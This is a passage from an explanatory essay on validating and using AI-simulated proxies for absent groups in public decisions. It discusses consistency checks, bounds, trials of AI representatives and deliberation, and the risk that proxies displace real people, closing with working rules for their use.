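A proxy that fails the consistency check has at least one wrong figure, because its figures can't all be true together, but a proxy that passes can still be wrong on every figure. Suppose real support is 60% among tenants, 40% among homeowners and 50% on a street with equal numbers of each, and a proxy reports 75%, 55% and 65%. Every figure is 15 points too high, but the street figure still lies between the other two, the proxy gives the same figures after every update, and it shows tenants keener than homeowners, as the experts expected.

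None of the three checks detects an error that shifts every answer by the same amount, unless an expert has a firm view about the level itself. Such errors are common. In Zerhoudi's data, all six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared variation was the same in every country.

The check against expectations is also unreliable if the experts and the model share a stereotype about tenants, because a faithful proxy would fail and a stereotyped one would pass. The builder should therefore investigate if a proxy fails this check, but stop if it fails the consistency check.

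#### Disagreement between proxies

Another option is to build several proxies and see whether they agree. Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement between models could reveal estimates that were off by more than 10 points. For differences between two countries, the models disagreed more about a wrong estimate than a right one 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a single country's figure, the rate was only 71%, because an error that all the models share doesn't make them disagree.

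Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they often err in the same direction. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all 16 models gave about as much information as 25 respondents, barely more than the 23 for the best model alone.

Comparing proxies built from different documents may be more informative than comparing different models given the same documents, though none of these studies tested this. For the tenants, a builder could make one proxy from posts on a renters' forum, another from complaints to the landlord and a third from a housing charity's reports. If they give 30%, 55% and 70% support, the planner learns that the answer depends on who wrote the documents. If they all give 55%, the agreement could still come from the model's own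 assumptions, so the builder should also run the model without documents.

#### Bounds

Some conclusions don't need a proxy. The earlier range for a street where 200 of the 1,000 households are silent tenants follows a general rule. If a share s of the people is missing and a proportion a of the others support the plan, overall support must lie between two *bounds*:

(1 − s)a and (1 − s)a + s

If 65% of the other 800 households support the plan, overall support is between 52% and 72%. If the council only wants to know whether most households are in favour, it doesn't need a simulated tenant.

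If only 50% of the 800 support the plan, the range is 40% to 60%, which doesn't settle the matter. The builder can narrow it to 46% to 54% by assuming, for example, that tenants' support is within 20 points of everyone else's. Anyone who rejects that assumption can use the wider range instead, whereas it is harder to remove an assumption from a proxy's single figure.

For the tenants alone, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so they give no information about what the tenants want. Bounds for the whole street can still be enough to make a decision about it without knowing the tenants' views.

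### Choosing a check

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest, so a builder should use the highest row that applies.

| Who can answer | Check | What the proxy can then support | What to report otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 or more of the group, picked at random | Correct the proxy with their answers, using a tuned weight | An estimate of the group's average, with its interval | The sample's own result |
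| A handful of the group, picked at random | Pool their answers with the proxy, weighted by its record on similar questions | A rough estimate, labelled as mostly the proxy's | What each person said |
| The whole population, but not the group separately | Add the predicted gap to the real overall result | An estimate for a familiar kind of group | The overall result, labelled as such |
| Similar groups only | Leave out each group in turn and widen the range by the errors | A range, with the reasons for thinking the errors carry over | The similar groups' results, under their own names |
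| The same group, but only later | Register predictions now and score them when the answers arrive | Nothing yet, but similar claims in future if it scores well | The group's last survey, with its date |
| People not yet born | Test an older model on later surveys against a no-change baseline | Forecasts of opinion over the period tested | A list of interests for a human trustee |
| Nobody | Consistency, stability, expert expectations and proxies from different documents | A list of possible concerns, without percentages | Bounds for the wider population, and "no answer" for the group |

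## Using a proxy in a real decision

The planner could use a list of the tenants' possible concerns to decide what to ask them, or attach it to the planning application as proof that the firm has considered the tenants. Accuracy tests can't predict which the planner will do. To find out, researchers have to give proxies to people who have a decision to make.

### An empty chair in a student assembly

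Fulay and Roy did this at a US university, where 19 undergraduates met for three days to recommend ways to make the campus more sustainable. The organisers paid the delegates but didn't select them at random, so the assembly attracted students who already cared about the subject. No staff took part. Students in an earlier assembly had struggled to play absent people from written descriptions, so Fulay and Roy built a tool that used GPT-4o to play them instead. They tried it for an hour in four small groups.

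1. Delegates spent 30 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversation.
2. From the transcript and a short description of the assembly, the model invented three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. Each had a life story, an income and a political leaning, and at least one had to have little interest in sustainability.
3. Delegates read the biographies aloud and chose a character to explore.
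4. The model wrote, in that character's voice, what they disagreed with and what the group had missed.
5. Delegates discussed whether to take these points into account. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the panel from the same character.

The model received no text by any of the groups it portrayed.

Delegates liked the tool. On what was evidently a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.2 for sparking discussion about missing perspectives and 5.6 for usefulness. The AI-written questions scored 5.4. Two groups put forward versions of questions from small-business characters, such as one about how to make sustainable practices affordable for smaller institutions. But delegates rejected most of the characters' questions, and some complained that the questions were too general or repeated their own. This was probably partly because the model was instructed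 to keep its questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the character's background.

Delegates' self-reported empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose, from an average of 4.8 before the assembly to 5.5 after the session. The tool may not have caused the increase, because delegates had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group. A control group could have role-played the absent people or spent ten minutes listing who was missing. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters represented their views. Students rated the characters as thought-provoking, but they might have rated stereotypes just as highly.

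One exchange suggests that a better use for the tool is to identify which real people to invite. After reading about an invented facilities worker, a student remarked that such workers know more than the university's president about where waste occurs. The organisers could have invited a real facilities worker from the same campus.

A bad portrayal can also hurt the group it portrays. Some delegates disagreed with characters who seemed too self-interested, and Fulay and Roy warn that a poor persona could make people think less of the views it was meant to highlight. Absent tenants can't respond if a proxy makes them seem selfish to councillors.

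### Agents whose users can correct them

*Habermolt* describes a platform where every agent has a user who can correct it. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges that its interview notes on the user are sufficient. It then writes an opinion and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a shared position. The platform combines the rankings to pick a winner, and recalculates the result whenever a user corrects their agent. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

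This correction loop makes the agent's initial accuracy less important. Suppose agents misstate three opinions in ten, and users fix every error they see. If all users check, no errors remain, but if only 9% check, about 27% of the opinions are still wrong. Corrections also show the builder where an agent went wrong.

Of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, or may never have looked. When someone does revise an opinion, the platform can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. The correction may update the agent's notes for future discussions, but it doesn't fix similar mistakes in past ones.

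The agents probably needed correcting. The opinions they wrote from stored notes had an average similarity to one another of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. This evidence is only suggestive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and similar opinions can be accurate if the users agree. Still, asking the person a few questions about the decision may be more useful than keeping a longer file on them.

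Most absent people can't correct a proxy, because they can't respond or don't know that it speaks for them. The planner could give the tenants a way to correct theirs by putting its statement through their letterboxes with a phone number to call. If few people correct an agent they signed up for, even fewer will probably correct one they never requested, so the planner shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

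### How people rate an agent that speaks for them

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether people would accept an agent taking part in their place. They recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI topic and each ending with a budget divided among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, one priority was to limit government surveillance.

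| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Answered an agent's questions, then left it to argue for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered a model's questions, then left it to set the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred having a representative to giving input to a single model, but they liked speaking for themselves best. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two processes and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table, representatives closed only about half of the gap.

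Participants generally said their agents had represented them accurately. Yet their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, which suggests that people value taking part for reasons other than accurate representation. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent to a discussion with other people, but the study didn't include such a discussion. They had also all answered questions about the topic before an agent spoke for them, so their ratings are weak evidence about tenants nobody has interviewed.

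The worry about manipulation has some basis. In about 6,000 discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact figures or spoke later. When Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment using only Google's models, having a representative in the discussion brought the final budget 6.2 percentage points closer to the simulated person's own preference. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4, more than half the benefit of having a representative. If the planner's simulated homeowners wrote longer messages than the simulated tenants, the result could tilt toward the homeowners for no good reason.

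Simulated people also make poor judges of whether someone has listened to them. In an earlier experiment on rules for AI agents, the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own agents had helped to write, but also in 69% of policies from groups in which they had no agent. So a simulated tenant's approval of the final site plan is weak evidence that the plan reflects the tenants' concerns.

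### Good discussion without human reasoning

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that AI discussions can look good while the reasoning in them differs from people's. In the study, groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Software rated how respectfully the agents spoke, how well they justified their views and how much they engaged with others. The agents averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for people at a European deliberative event.

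The agents did worse on the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which measures whether people's choices fit their reasons. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. If two people give similar weight to the considerations, they should also rank the options similarly. The index compares these two similarities, both measured as correlations, for every pair of participants:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |similarity of considerations − similarity of rankings|

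Suppose two residents' views on the considerations correlate at 0.6, but their rankings of the site plans correlate at only 0.2. The difference is 0.4, so their index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. People who disagree can still have a high index, as long as they disagree about the options roughly as much as they disagree about the considerations.

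The real assemblies raised the index by about 0.10 on average. AI discussions raised it by about 0.03 when the prompt explained how to deliberate well, and lowered it on some ethically contested topics, such as begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. They did best on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, a concrete local issue like the bus depot.

Kreia Umbelino and Veri found a similar gap in a study that Flechtner cites. They tested 54 models individually. People scored 0.34 on average and the models scored 0.18, but more than half of the models did about as well as people.

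The AI groups also began with only about a third of the variety of views found in the assemblies. This is partly because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and a temperature of 0. Groups that mixed models from different companies still had only about half the human variety.

Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. This made their starting views more varied than people's, but discussion still didn't improve the index. The personas came to agree more about the considerations, by about as much as people had, but their rankings moved no closer together. Flechtner describes this as a reversal of the human pattern, but the figures support a narrower claim, because people had come to agree more on both. The instruction to each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" may have kept the rankings from changing.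 The test covered only three topics and two models, and newer models may do better.

The critique matters most when a proxy is used to predict what absent people would accept after a discussion. When a simulated tenant mentions noise, the council can judge whether noise matters and ask the real tenants about it. But if the simulated tenant agrees to give up parking in return for a new crossing, the council would have to trust that the model weighs the two as the tenants would.

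Flechtner accepts models as tools that support people's own reasoning, but not as participants whose contributions count in their own right. The student assembly kept its characters fairly close to the role of tools, because delegates decided which of the characters' points to use.

### Whether proxies displace people

A proxy that reasoned exactly as the tenants do could still leave them worse off if the council stopped inviting them. One delegate at the student assembly warned that the tool could "actually stifle diverse voices" by being a poor substitute for bringing them in.

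*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection in a review of 16 papers and products that explored replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a benefit, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm.

Agnew and colleagues argue that participation also gives people power. A participant can withhold information, drop out or report unethical treatment to a journalist. A model can't use these powers on the participant's behalf, so control passes to the developer. Better models might represent minority opinions more accurately, but they would not give that control back to participants. Agnew and colleagues accept that a community may want to give up its role, but say that someone should ask the community first.

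*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) raises further problems with using models to represent voters. People can change their minds when they meet those who disagree with them, but an agent based on a survey treats their preferences as fixed. People who lose a vote can also see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. A homeowner outvoted by forty simulated tenants would have no such reason. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions, but they see a place for them in informal public debate, for example to translate or simplify information for citizens.

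High satisfaction ratings could make it easier to replace people with agents. If people consider an agent almost as fair as speaking for themselves, an organisation that wants to save money has a good excuse to stop inviting them.

Low and Duys, founders of the Habermolt platform, respond to such concerns in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They say agents are for cases where "the door has stayed shut because humans were too expensive to convene". Most people are never invited to the meetings that affect them, so the realistic alternative to a proxy is often no voice. Low and Duys agree that predicting what someone would prefer does not give an agent a mandate to act for them.

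The reply that the alternative is no voice at all is strongest for people nobody can ask, such as future generations or an incapacitated patient without family. It is weak for the tenants, because the planner could knock on their doors in an afternoon. An organisation can also set up this reply by cutting its consultation budget and then calling consultation too expensive. Anyone who makes it should have to show what asking people would cost.

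#### Evidence that could settle the question

This dispute is about what organisations do once they have a proxy, so better accuracy scores wouldn't settle it. Researchers could test this with, say, 60 councils that face similar planning decisions. They would randomly assign 20 to follow their usual procedure, 20 to use a proxy as well, and 20 to receive the proxy's cost as extra money for contacting residents. Over the next two years, they would count how many affected people each council consulted. They would also ask a random sample of affected people, including those no council had contacted, whether the decisions reflected their concerns.

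If councils with proxies consulted at least as many people as those following their usual procedure, and affected people preferred the decisions made with proxies, that would support Low and Duys. If the councils with proxies consulted fewer people, that would support the delegate's warning. Comparing them with the councils given extra money would show whether knocking on doors was a better use of the same budget.

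None of the trials comes close to this. *EJAI* (2026) includes the kind of comparison that the student assembly lacked. Fifteen people prepared for simulated town hall meetings about data centres, using a map and documents, the same material with a chatbot, or a system that also had stakeholder personas and pointed out missing data. But they were playing residents, so the study can't show whether real residents would gain a voice. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes adding agents for underrepresented perspectives to human discussions as a "natural next step".

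### Working rules

Until there is better evidence, it is safest to assume that a proxy will displace people unless its users take steps to prevent it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes conditions for using simulated populations in public policy. The following rules for proxies draw on those conditions and on the trials.

1. Use the proxy to find questions to ask and people to consult. If a simulated tenant mentions noise at night, the planner should ask a real tenant about it before telling the council that the tenants are worried.
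2. Give the proxy no vote, and leave simulated people out of any majority or consensus score. Otherwise, the length of their messages or the order in which they speak could affect the result.
3. Show the source and uncertainty of each claim, and keep both in every summary. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation enters the official record, later decisions may treat it as an established baseline, even if everyone knew at first that it was imperfect.
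4. Name one person who answers for the output. Record who commissioned the proxy, who chose its questions and who tested it. Luo and colleagues say that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. The housing firm wants to build on the depot, so someone independent should test its proxy.
5. Let the represented group, or an independent advocate if it can't respond, contest the output before anyone acts on it. Members need a plain-language copy, an account of what the proxy can't capture, and a formal way to object. Luo and colleagues also want them involved earlier, in choosing the scenarios and what to measure.
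6. Don't use the proxy against the people it represents. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or plan deportations. A housing firm could similarly use simulated neighbours to find the wording least likely to provoke objections.
7. Decide in advance when someone must ask real people. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the researcher Claudio Novelli says that a political party could use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. The planner could likewise use a proxy while sketching early designs, but should speak to the tenants before the firm fixes the building's height or tells the council what they would accept. If nobody answers the door after several visits at different times, the report to the council should list those visits and state that the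 tenants' views are unknown.
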